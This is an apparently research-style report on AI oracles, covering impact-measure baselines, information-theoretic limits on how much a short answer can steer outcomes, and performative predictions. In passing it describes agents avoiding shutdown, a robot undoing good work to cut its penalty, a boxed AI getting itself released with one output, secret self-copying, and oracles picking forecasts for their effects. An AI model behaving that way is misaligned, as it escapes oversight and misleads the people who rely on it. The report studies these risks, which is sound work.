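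A constant answer of "no" lowers the chance of failure by 15 points or raises it by 5, depending on whether it is compared with silence or with having no system. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system should compare with having no system, since that includes the effects of the system's presence. Comparing with silence suits an operator who already has an audience and must decide whether to publish today. That comparison leaves out the effect of creating the audience's expectations, which are what make silence alarming.

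Comparing an answer with a coin flip measures the effect of *which* answer comes out, but not the effect of there being an answer at all. The coin's two divergences average 0.62 bits, which is the mutual information in the earlier example where a coin secretly replaced the oracle. For a machine stuck on "no", the result also depends on what "permitted" means. If it covers every answer the rules allow, the "no" has shifted the outcome by 42.5 points. If it covers only what this machine can print, "no" is the only option, so a random choice gives the same answer and the measured influence is zero.

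The bank's state on Monday is the easiest baseline to observe, but the worst for separating the machine's effect from other causes. With this baseline, every failure by Friday is attributed to the machine, including those that would have happened anyway. The divergence is infinite because the bank is open on Monday, so the probability that it is closed at that moment is zero.

### Baselines in research on side effects

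Researchers who train AI agents to act met the same choice when they tried to stop the agents from doing needless damage. An impact measure is a penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts, a baseline state and a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. At each step the agent receives

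task reward − β × distance from the baseline

where β sets how heavily impact counts.

Their first example shows what goes wrong if the baseline is the world's original state. A robot crosses a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the original state, and the robot would be penalized for that, so it takes the dish off the belt. An oracle with this baseline would have a reason to answer "no" about every bank, however unsound, because that answer keeps the most banks open.

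An *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the robot now leaves the sushi alone, but it has a reason to undo its own good work. If it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have destroyed it, the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays whole, so the robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An oracle rewarded for a timely warning could likewise reduce its penalty by publishing a false reassurance the next day.

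*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a *stepwise* inaction baseline instead, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each effect once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by reversing it. However, this baseline includes everything the agent has already set in motion. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Doing nothing would then leave the door open, so the robot has no reason to close it. The oracle's equivalent is an audience that has read "no" for a hundred days and given up reading accounts. That habit means silence on day 101 would frighten them, but the habit is now part of the baseline, so another "no" counts as a large reassurance.

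Krakovna and colleagues assume that doing nothing has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This holds for a robot in an empty room. But for an oracle with an audience, saying nothing is different from not existing, as the 40% and 20% figures show.

A low-impact answer is not necessarily a good one, whichever baseline is used. In the discussion under her post, Vika explains that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. If the bank is a fraud and ought to close, an answer that leaves its chances at 20% has no impact and helps no one.

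*Relative reachability* measures distance from the baseline by lost possibilities. The penalty is how much harder it has become to reach each state of the world than it would have been from the baseline, averaged over all states, counting gains as zero. Suppose there are only two states, bank open and bank failed. An open bank can fail, but a failed bank cannot reopen. If the answer causes a bank to fail that would have stayed open, the open state can no longer be reached and the penalty is 1/2. If the answer saves a bank that would have failed, the penalty is 0.

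*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do at goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals needn't resemble what the designers want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so an answer that rescued the bank could be penalised too. Gains are included deliberately, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue its goals, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

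The formula measures the agent's own abilities. Turner points out, in a comment under Vika's post, that such a calculation would never register a vase broken on the other side of the planet. It could also miss the loss of depositors' savings, which are vital to them but almost irrelevant to what the oracle could later achieve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but someone still has to choose which action counts as the baseline.

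### Exempting the message

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the "no system" baseline literally. The signal that switches on their AI runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* measures success at its task, *R* measures how much the world is likely to differ between X and ¬X, and μ is the weight on that difference.

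"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests comparing the two worlds using billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* could then be the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any combination of values. KL divergence would not work if the description of the world includes X, because it would be infinite, as it was for Monday's bank. Only predictable differences should count. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast and this happens to decide a tied election, its impact is still low, because almost anything could have tipped the result. The effect of a constant yes about a bank does count, because anyone could predict the queue.

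They also put the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on, and its mere existence makes no difference to them. But an answer reveals that the AI is on. Even the fact that it had done something might get into the news and affect economic policy or the future of AI research. There may then be no safe value of μ. As the operators lower μ, the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

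Their remedy is to exempt the message. A second device in the box produces a random message whenever the AI is off, and *R* compares worlds in which the same message O came out:

R = max |P(world | X, O) − P(world | ¬X, O)|

Apply this to the bank, with its financial condition held fixed. In one world the AI printed yes, and in the other the random device did. The depositors cannot tell which, so they react identically and the bank has a 90% chance of failing in both. The difference is zero, and so is the penalty. The same is true of a no. If the AI were also secretly copying itself onto other computers, that would happen only in the first world, and *R* would register it. (Without holding the bank's condition fixed, an accurate AI could incur a penalty for being right, because its yes is evidence of a weak bank and a random yes isn't.)

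The exemption leaves the AI like an oracle in a perfect box. It can still choose whichever message best serves its task, regardless of how the message affects its readers. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message remains dangerous.

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose exempting a result instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random device does so if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good, and *R* compares worlds in which they make that announcement. A random pick would be the best stock once in a thousand tries, so the AI's world has to resemble one in which people got lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a probability pump, because the AI takes something that could have happened without it and makes it likely. If the AI always picks the best stock, it supplies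 log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, of optimisation power. With only two stocks, it would supply one bit.

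## How much a one-bit answer can steer, and how much it can change

A yes/no oracle is like an AI that picks the better of two stocks. Whichever answer it gives, a coin flip would have given the same answer half the time, and the same readers would have reacted in the same way. This limits how far the oracle's choice of answer can move an outcome.

### Why the divergence shrinks on the way

The general version is Wentworth's theorem that the number of bits never grows along a chain of causes. Let A be the answer and Y the outcome. Let P be the distribution in the actual case, where the oracle chooses the answer, and Q the distribution in the reference case. The theorem assumes that only the system differs between the two cases, so the readers and the rest of the world respond to a given answer in the same way in both, and P(Y | A) = Q(Y | A).

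The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence. To find how far apart P and Q are on the pair (A, Y), one takes the divergence for one variable and adds the average divergence that remains for the other once the first is known. Either variable can come first. Writing D(A) for the divergence between P and Q at the answer, and similarly for the rest:

1. Taking the answer first gives D(A, Y) = D(A) + D(Y | A).
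2. The last term is zero, because the world responds to each answer identically in both cases. So D(A, Y) = D(A).
3. Taking the outcome first gives D(A, Y) = D(Y) + D(A | Y).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, so D(A, Y) ≥ D(Y).
5. Putting steps 2 and 4 together, D(Y) ≤ D(A).

The answers of a machine that always says yes about the bank diverge from those of a fair coin by log₂(1/0.5), or exactly 1 bit. At the outcome, the chance of failure is 90% with the machine and 47.5% with the coin, which gives the divergence of 0.59 bits found earlier.

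The missing 0.41 bits are the term D(A | Y) from step 3. Suppose someone hears only what happened to the bank and believes that a coin chose the answer. If the bank failed, she is 95% sure that the answer was yes, and learning that it was gives her 0.08 bits. If the bank survived, she gives yes a probability of only 10%, and learning that the answer was yes gives her 3.39 bits. After a yes, the bank fails nine times in ten, so the average is 0.41 bits. This information is missing because banks sometimes survive a yes and sometimes fail after a no, so the outcome doesn't fully reveal the answer. If banks always failed after a yes and never after a no, the outcome would carry the whole bit.

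Each further link can reduce the divergence more. If depositors learn the answer only from a newspaper that prints the wrong word one time in ten, the divergence is 1 bit at the machine, 0.53 bits in the newspaper and 0.36 bits at the bank.

The result is older than Wentworth's use of it. Information theory textbooks prove it for simple chains and relate it to the second law of thermodynamics. For example, if enough steps separate someone's tidying of a room from its present state, the room no longer shows much trace of it.

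### When the alternative is silence

Suppose somebody plays an online game for an hour through a device that sends 10,000 binary inputs a second, 36 million in all. If the game would receive random inputs in her absence, anything she can reliably make happen in it must already have had a probability of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000. But when a player walks away, the game receives only zeros because nobody is pressing any keys. Any other sequence then has a reference probability of zero, so the divergence at her inputs is infinite and the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

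The bank oracle has the same problem if the reference case is a machine that prints nothing. That machine has zero probability of printing "yes", so the divergence at the answer is log₂(1/0), which is infinite. The divergence at the outcome is only 0.79 bits, because the bank has a 40% chance of failing after silence and a 90% chance after "yes". The theorem still holds, but its limit on the divergence at the outcome is infinite and therefore useless.

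A tiny change to the baseline restores the limit. If the silent machine has a fault that makes it print yes one day in a thousand, the depositors would hardly notice, but the maximum divergence, reached by a constant yes, falls from infinity to log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

With a fair coin as the baseline, the ceiling is 1 bit whichever word the oracle prints. With any other split between yes and no, one word would have a probability below one half, and its ceiling would be above 1 bit. This is a good reason to use random permitted answers as the baseline here, although we cannot determine whether the town would be better off without an oracle by counting permitted answers.

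### At most 2^k times as likely

A similar comparison limits the probability of any particular event. Say the oracle must choose from a list of 2^k answers, so that its answer carries at most k bits. Replace it secretly with a device that picks from the list at random. Whatever the oracle would have said in a given situation, the device says the same thing one time in 2^k, and on those occasions the event is exactly as likely as it would have been with the oracle. The device's other picks can only add to the event's probability. Therefore

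P(event with the oracle) ≤ 2^k × P(event with random permitted answers)

For the bank, k is 1 and random answers give a 47.5% chance of failure, so no yes/no oracle could raise it above 95%. The actual figure after a yes is 90%. (With no system the chance is only 20%, and 90% is 4.5 times that. That doesn't break the bound, which concerns only random answers.)

The bound holds however clever or knowledgeable the oracle is, because the argument applies to each situation separately. Wentworth's theorem requires more care about what the oracle knows. Suppose a hiker is lost on a ridge, equally likely to be on the north or south side, and rescuers can search only one side before dark. An oracle that knows where he is says "north" half the time, just as a coin would. If we count only how often each word appears, the divergence at the answer is zero. But his chance of rescue rises from a half to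 a certainty, which is a divergence of one bit at the outcome.

The theorem assumes that an answer leads to the same results whether it comes from the oracle or the coin, and that assumption fails here. The oracle says "north" only when the hiker is on the north side, while the coin says it regardless of where he is, so the rescuers get different results from the same word. Treating the hiker's position and the answer as a pair fixes this. For each position, the coin matches the oracle half the time, so the pair's distribution with the oracle diverges from its distribution with the coin by 1 bit, and the theorem holds again.

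How much the 2^k bound is worth depends on the length of the list and on how dangerous random answers would be.

| Chance of the event under random answers | Length of answer | Highest possible chance with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 bit | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 bits | no limit |
| 47.5% | 1 bit | 95% |
| 50% or more | 1 bit | no limit |

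In the first row, the bound is a strong guarantee that requires no trust in the oracle. In the third, it rules nothing out, because 2^20 is 1,048,576 and a probability can't exceed one. Twenty bits is a very short message. Five freely chosen letters allow nearly 12 million possible messages, which is more than 23 bits.

The first column is also hard to fill in. To be 95% confident that random answers cause the disaster no more than once in a million times, one would need about three million random answers in a row without a disaster. Readers would have to believe the answers were all real, since people who knew about the test would react differently. In practice, somebody would have to estimate the figure by thinking about what each permitted answer might lead people to do, which is feasible for two answers but not for a million.

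Statisticians use the same arithmetic for a different purpose. Analysts often set aside some data, a holdout set, to check whether a pattern is real. If they keep adjusting their model after each check, it starts to fit chance patterns in the holdout set too. Reusing data can mislead badly. In a simulation, David Freedman picked out the variables that looked significant and then ran a regression on the same data, which appeared to confirm relationships that did not exist.

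Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit the risk that an analysis chosen after seeing earlier results will mislead. They do this by counting the possible messages those results could convey. Suppose the next analysis would mislead with a probability of at most β if the analyst had fixed it before seeing any results. If the results so far fit into k bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2^k versions of that analysis. The total risk is therefore at most 2^k × β, whatever distribution the data come from. With β at one in a million and 10 bits of results, the risk is at most about one in a thousand. One of their methods, SparseValidate, lets the analyst ask yes/no questions about the holdout set. Its guarantee relies on the whole exchange fitting into few bits, which it does when most of the checks find nothing wrong.

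### What the reader brings

Both bounds leave out the effort of the people who act on the answer, because those people make the same effort in the reference case. Suppose the hiker could be in any of 1,000 places on each side of the ridge. A person who checked one place at random would find him once in 2,000 tries. Rescuers who search a whole side, chosen at random, find him half the time, and with the oracle's answer they always find him. Going from one chance in 2,000 to certainty is worth about 11 bits, of which the rescuers supply about ten and the oracle supplies one.

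The same correct answer would have achieved nothing if the rescuers had stayed at home. It also would have made no difference to whether they found him if they had a helicopter and could cover both sides before dark. So a change in what people are able to do can raise or lower the effect of a one-bit answer, even when the answer stays the same.

Readers can also bring their own knowledge. A yes/no answer that tells a stranger nothing useful may complete a plan for someone who has been working on it for a year. Wentworth asked, as a separate question, how much learning one more bit can increase a person's control.

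### A password worth a million bits

Wentworth conjectured that observing n more bits lets a system perform at most n more bits of optimisation. For this question, he measured optimisation by the range of results an actor can choose from. The measure is the number of bits an onlooker could learn from the outcome about the actor's goal, if that goal were picked at random from a very long list. An actor that can bring about any of 16 results at will scores 4 bits, while an actor that can produce only one result scores zero, however large its effect.

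His small example fits the conjecture. An everyday version is a lamp whose wiring somebody reverses at random each night, so that "up" is as likely to mean off as on. A woman who can't see the wiring has an even chance of getting light whichever way she sets the switch, so she has zero bits of control over the lamp. If she looks at the wiring, which is one bit of observation, she can choose light or darkness, which is one bit of control.

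Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel carries a million-bit message if the sender also enters the correct 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers only zeros. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in a quadrillion attempts, so on average the channel carries about a billionth of a bit of what she wants to send. If she learns the password, she can send all million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of control.

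Most of that gain comes with the last few bits. If she already knows 49 bits of the password and has one attempt, she will guess the last bit correctly half the time, so she gains about 500,000 bits on average. A yes/no answer that gives her the last bit adds the other 500,000.

The same yes/no answer would be nearly useless to someone who knew none of the password. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an output can improve anybody's chance of guessing a fact about the input. Maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so a yes or no can at most double the chance of guessing the password, from 1 in 2^50 to 1 in 2^49. The leakage is often below that limit. Suppose a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is sent over a line that loses half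 of the bits it carries, so the receiver sees 0, 1 or "lost". Three possible outputs would allow 1.58 bits of leakage, but the actual leakage is 0.58 bits, because the receiver's chance of guessing the bit rises only from 50% to 75%.

One bit of observation can add only a limited amount of control, and the limit depends on how much control the actor already had. Someone who can't see a fair bit can still guess it and be right half the time. Not knowing whether she guessed right lowers her control by at most one more bit. So seeing the bit can at most double her control and then add two bits. In the lamp example, she had no control beforehand and gained one bit. Someone who could already send 500,000 bits on average gained another 500,000.

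Besides the password, she has to know that the channel exists, where to enter the password and what will happen when she does. In a toy world made of logic gates, writing out these rules bit by bit would take more than a million bits, because each copied bit requires its own set of addresses. But the rules are regular, so a short description like "copy the whole message" covers them all. She doesn't need to know how the mechanism works, just as a thief with a stolen bank card doesn't need to know how the cash machine works. Still, the password is powerful only because someone has already built the lock and put something valuable behind it.

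### What the limits on control measure

The kind of one-for-one limit Wentworth had in mind does hold for entropy. Each bit of entropy removed beyond what could be removed without observing the system requires one bit of information about it. Touchette and Lloyd first proved this in their 2000 letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

They illustrate this with a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. Flipping it blindly doesn't make its state any more predictable. A controller that reads the state first can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0. If the two states were equally likely at the start, the controller has read one bit and removed one bit of entropy. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper, adds a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller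 gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy.

The longer paper's proof groups together all the occasions on which the controller takes the same action. Because the action doesn't vary within a group, the controller can lower that group's entropy by no more than the best blind controller could from some starting point. Before the controller acts, though, the group is already less uncertain than the full range of starting states, because the controller has put similar states together. On average, this initial reduction in entropy equals the mutual information between the state and the action. Recombining the groups at the end can only raise the entropy, which gives the inequality.

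The password doesn't break this limit because learning it removes almost no entropy. The channel almost certainly delivers zeros without the password and certainly delivers the sender's message with it, so the outcome is almost perfectly predictable either way. Learning the password changes which outcome occurs, and Wentworth's measure counts that change while entropy does not.

The phrase "from some starting point" in the proof means that the theorem's blind allowance is the best any blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, including ones that suit it much better than the actual one. *Proof Explained*, a step-by-step guide to the theorem, shows why this matters with a guessing game. The state is a string of five binary digits. If the player names the string correctly, it turns into 00000. If not, it turns into one of the other 31 strings at random.

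Suppose a player knows that the string is one of two equally likely strings, so its entropy is 1 bit. If somebody tells her which it is, she names it and the entropy falls to zero. If she has to guess, she is wrong half the time and the entropy rises to about 3.48 bits. One bit of information therefore leaves the entropy 3.48 bits lower than guessing from the same position would. The theorem still holds, because a blind player who starts from a known string can keep the entropy at zero, which makes the allowance zero, and the informed player removed only 1 bit. But someone deciding whether to consult an oracle can't choose an easier starting point, so her gain is 3.48 bits.

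The next table applies all four measures to one case. A reader has decided which message to send, and an oracle tells her the 50-bit password. In the reference case, she receives 50 random bits instead and enters those. In the last row, her message is assumed to encode a goal picked at random.

| Quantity | With random bits | With the password | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of what the channel delivers from the reference case | 0 | 50 bits | 50 bits, by Wentworth's theorem |
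| Chance that her chosen message arrives | 1 in 2^50 | certain | 2^50 times the chance under random answers |
| Entropy of what the channel delivers, once she has chosen | almost 0 | 0 | Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, which allows this easily |
| What the delivered message reveals about a randomly picked goal | about a billionth of a bit | about a million bits | the conjecture's limit of 50 extra bits, which is false |

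The first two rows reach their limits exactly, so the counterexample does not violate the bounds on an oracle's answers. The million bits in the last row measure the reader's freedom to send whatever she likes. The oracle gave her that freedom by revealing the password, but it did not determine which message she sent. To get her to send a particular message, it would need either a longer answer or a reader who already meant to send it.

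### A short message with an enormous result

A natural objection to counting bits is that a short message might have enormous effects. Suppose someone sends a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent machine, which then rearranges the whole world. The code is only a few thousand bits long, so with random typing as the baseline, the sender has done only a small amount of optimisation despite the size of the effect.

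Wentworth accepted the example but replied that a message just long enough to start such a machine can't also specify the machine's aim. The sender gets whatever aim goes with those few lines. Choosing among 1,024 possible aims would take another 10 bits. In this sense, the sender still can't steer the world to a specific target unless the world was already likely to end up there once the machine was running.

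This is a good answer to the worry that a short message might give its sender detailed control, but it doesn't reassure anyone who fears the machine. If every program that fits into those few lines leads to ruin, it hardly matters that the sender couldn't choose between kinds of ruin. A sender with very little choice may also achieve its goal exactly, if one of the available messages leads to it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* describes a worst case in which the confined AI needs only one output that leads people to release it. A single bit is enough if the AI has two possible outputs and one of them would get it released.

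A simpler machine shows where the rest of the optimisation comes from. Suppose a button opens all 1,000 doors in a building, and they all stay shut unless someone presses it. In principle, there are 2^1,000 combinations of open and shut doors, so having every door open is a 1,000-bit result when measured against that range. But the person at the button can't open the front door and keep the back one shut. She can choose between only two of the combinations, so she contributes one bit. The electrician who wired all the doors to one button contributed the other 999.

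The same limit applies to expected losses as to probabilities. If the bank's failure would cost depositors £100 million, random answers would cost them £47.5 million on average, and no yes/no oracle could raise that above £95 million. At a bank a hundred times larger, the ceiling would be £9.5 billion, because a one-bit answer can at most double the expected loss from random answers, however large that loss is.

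A short answer limits the choice among outcomes but not their size. Suppose the engineers at a dam ask an oracle whether to open the gates, and follow its answer. A "yes" floods the valley below, and it takes one bit whether the reservoir is a pond or a lake 50 miles long. The oracle can't flood the next valley instead, and it would need about 10 bits to pick one dam out of a thousand. But this limit doesn't protect the residents of the valley below. A coin toss would flood them half the time, and a one-bit answer can double that chance, which makes the flood certain. The residents would be safer if the engineers asked the oracle only questions they would be willing to settle by tossing a coin.

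## Predictions that help to make themselves true

The bounds on a one-bit answer hold whatever the oracle is trying to achieve, so we can't use them to predict which answer it will give. The obvious approach is to ask the oracle for the correct answer. That instruction is clear for a question about tomorrow's rain, which the forecast doesn't affect, but not for a question about whether the bank will fail, because the forecast changes the bank's chance of failing.

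Suppose the bank oracle publishes a probability instead of a yes or no. The *reaction function* R(p) is the chance that the bank fails after the public has read a forecast of p. A forecast is *self-consistent* if R(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have read it and reacted. If a forecast of 40% frightens enough depositors to raise the chance of failure to 60%, then R(0.4) = 0.6 and the forecast is 20 points too low. Changing the forecast to 60% may not help, because that could raise the chance to 75%.

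### A doubt from 1928 and a proof from 1954

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, traces the problem back to Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory. In 1928 he argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because if a forecast had enough authority and reach, people would act on it and change the outcomes it described.

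In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction can also defeat itself, as when a forecast of light traffic leads so many drivers to take a road that it becomes congested. Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, and in a 1957 book he doubted that exact predictions about society were possible.

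That reply came from Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and from Herbert Simon in the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They studied prices. Simon studied elections, in which a published forecast may draw voters towards the leader or towards the candidate who is behind. All three concluded that a correct public prediction can exist. For a single number between 0 and 1, the argument has four steps:

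1. Whatever the forecast, the outcome also lies between 0 and 1.
2. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, so R(0) − 0 is zero or positive.
3. If the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher, so R(1) − 1 is zero or negative.
4. If R is continuous, the gap R(p) − p can't get from positive to negative without passing through zero. Where it is zero, R(p) = p.

For example, suppose that forecasting a traffic jam with probability p keeps some drivers at home, so that the chance of a jam becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecast of 0% leads to an 80% chance, and a forecast of 100% leads to a 20% chance. A forecast of 50% is accurate because it leads to a 50% chance. Extending the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

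Step 4 relies on R being continuous, meaning that it never jumps, but R can jump where somebody acts on a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast up to 70% therefore leads to a 90% risk, and any higher forecast leads to a 20% risk, so no forecast is correct.

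A crowd can smooth out such jumps. If ten thousand depositors each have their own threshold for withdrawing money, a slightly higher forecast prompts only a few of them to withdraw, unless those few frighten the rest. But continuity may also fail for other reasons. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

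### When accuracy selects the outcome

The 1954 argument guarantees at least one self-consistent prediction, but there may be several. Suppose that forecasts of 5%, 30% and 90% for the bank would each come true. The 30% forecast is a tipping point, because a slightly lower one would calm the depositors and a slightly higher one would alarm them. An oracle instructed to publish a correct probability could obey by publishing any of the three.

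An oracle rewarded for accuracy gives whichever answer is more likely to be right once people have read it. The yes/no oracle described earlier said no when asked whether the bank would fail, but switched to yes once the depositors became excitable enough, although nobody had given it a preference for failing banks. A no is right 95% of the time, so the oracle switches as soon as a yes would be right more often than that. If the failure rate after a yes rose from 94% to 96%, the oracle's switch would turn a bank that probably survives into one that almost certainly fails.

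Asking for probabilities doesn't solve this. Forecasters usually use a *proper scoring rule*, under which someone who can't affect an event gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. One such rule charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

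q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero for an honest forecast. The first measures how uncertain the event is, which an ordinary forecaster cannot change. But a forecaster whose published number moves q can lower the first term by making the event more predictable. For the bank, the three self-consistent forecasts of 5%, 30% and 90% have penalties of 0.048, 0.21 and 0.09, so of these the system would publish 5%. If the highest forecast were 97% instead of 90%, its penalty would be 0.029 and the system would publish 97%.

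Other proper rules have the same weakness. A theorem used in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* implies that under any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of q, so it is always highest at q = 0 or q = 1, where the event is impossible or certain.

In Hudson's hospital, the most accurate forecast for those patients is a 70% chance of death, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care. Nine out of ten then die, and the squared penalty averages 0.13. Any higher forecast would save most of them but raise the average penalty above 0.41.

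Training on historical data doesn't directly reward a system for changing outcomes, because its predictions can't affect events that have already happened. Hudson lists four ways in which a system could still start choosing predictions for their effects. It might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever systems proved most accurate in use. A system that learned only from history might keep pursuing a good score in a setting where it can influence events. Or developers might stop using gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. Hudson doesn't claim to have found a deployed system in which any of these happened.

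### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the older debate into machine learning, where a single model makes predictions about many people. Suppose a lender's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the lender charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that appear after people have reacted to it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. It is *optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

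A biased coin illustrates the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one. Suppose the coin lands heads with a chance of 0.6 + 0.2p after a forecast of p. A forecast of 75% is stable because it produces a 75% chance of heads (0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75), and its squared penalty averages 0.188. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest average penalty, is 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, so the forecast is more than six points too high, but the penalty falls to 0.183 because the coin has become more predictable. Anyone who wants to know the chance of heads would be better off with the stable forecast, despite its worse score.

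However, stability is a weak reason to choose a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because using one produces data that never give a reason to change it, even if a different model would have a much lower error. They also divide a new model's error into its error on today's data and the change in error when people react to the model. They call lowering the first part learning and lowering the second part steering. This report calls lowering the second part steering only if a person or training process selected the model because of that lower error.

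The usual way to look for a stable model is to train one, use it, collect new data and train again. With the coin, a first forecast of 50% leads to heads 70% of the time. A forecast of 70% leads to 74%, and a forecast of 74% to 74.8%, so each round leaves a fifth of the previous error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining closes in on a single stable model whenever

ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the data affect the slope of the error function, and γ how sharply that function curves around its lowest point. For the coin, the product is 0.2. Under some further smoothness assumptions, stable and optimal models are also close together when reactions are mild. In general they can be far apart, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) looks for ways to reach the optimum directly.

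If people react more strongly, finding a stable model can become very hard. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show that once the product is slightly above 1, the problem is PPAD-complete. This means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would change alone) in general games, a problem nobody knows how to solve quickly. This holds even if the error is a squared distance and people's reactions follow a straight-line rule. A method that learns about the reactions only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model.

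Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about a different version of the problem. In this version, a prediction can change the outcome but not the facts about a person that the forecaster used, and the forecaster may choose among predictions at random. Stable predictions can then be found efficiently, however much R jumps. The method starts with an algorithm that keeps its accumulated errors small even if an opponent picks the outcomes after seeing its forecasts. The forecaster runs this algorithm for many rounds, saves the prediction rule from each round, and answers each new question with a saved rule picked at random. The errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as much data halves them. The two results are compatible because Anagnostides and colleagues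 require a single set of parameters that is itself stable.

Perdomo also shows how little such a prediction may be worth. In one example, an event's chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%, so no single forecast is correct. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% of the time after the second, or half the time overall. Only someone who could tell the two forecasts apart would find fault with them. Yet their squared penalty is 0.25, the worst that any forecast could get here, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would be wrong just one time in a hundred, for a penalty of 0.01.

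Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its power to shape the data. The same example is a warning about oracles that advise the public. Forecasts of 0% and 100% get equal scores for accuracy, but the first makes the event almost impossible and the second makes it almost certain. Something other than accuracy would therefore have to determine which forecast the system gives.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

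When several answers are self-consistent, a capable system could learn to pick the one whose consequences it prefers. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes to remove that choice by having the oracle report a whole set of probabilities, which a fixed rule determines. The proposal leaves the oracle's influence alone. Heitzig doesn't regard influence as a fault, because people consult an oracle so that its answer will affect what they do. Heitzig also rejects predicting as if nobody will read the answer, since somebody will.

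The main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, but 0.8 is unstable. If the forecast were slightly lower than 0.8, people's reactions would pull the chance of success down towards 0.1, and if it were slightly higher, they would push the chance up towards 0.9. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is 0.4.

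One might ask for the smallest set that contains the chance which results from publishing it. But {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify and have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set and the oracle would have to choose again. Heitzig's stronger condition takes account of the fact that a reader may narrow the set down and act on only part of it. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }

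where f(C′) is the chance of success once people act on C′. Whichever part of the answer people act on, the result is still in the set, and each number in the set results from some way of reading it.

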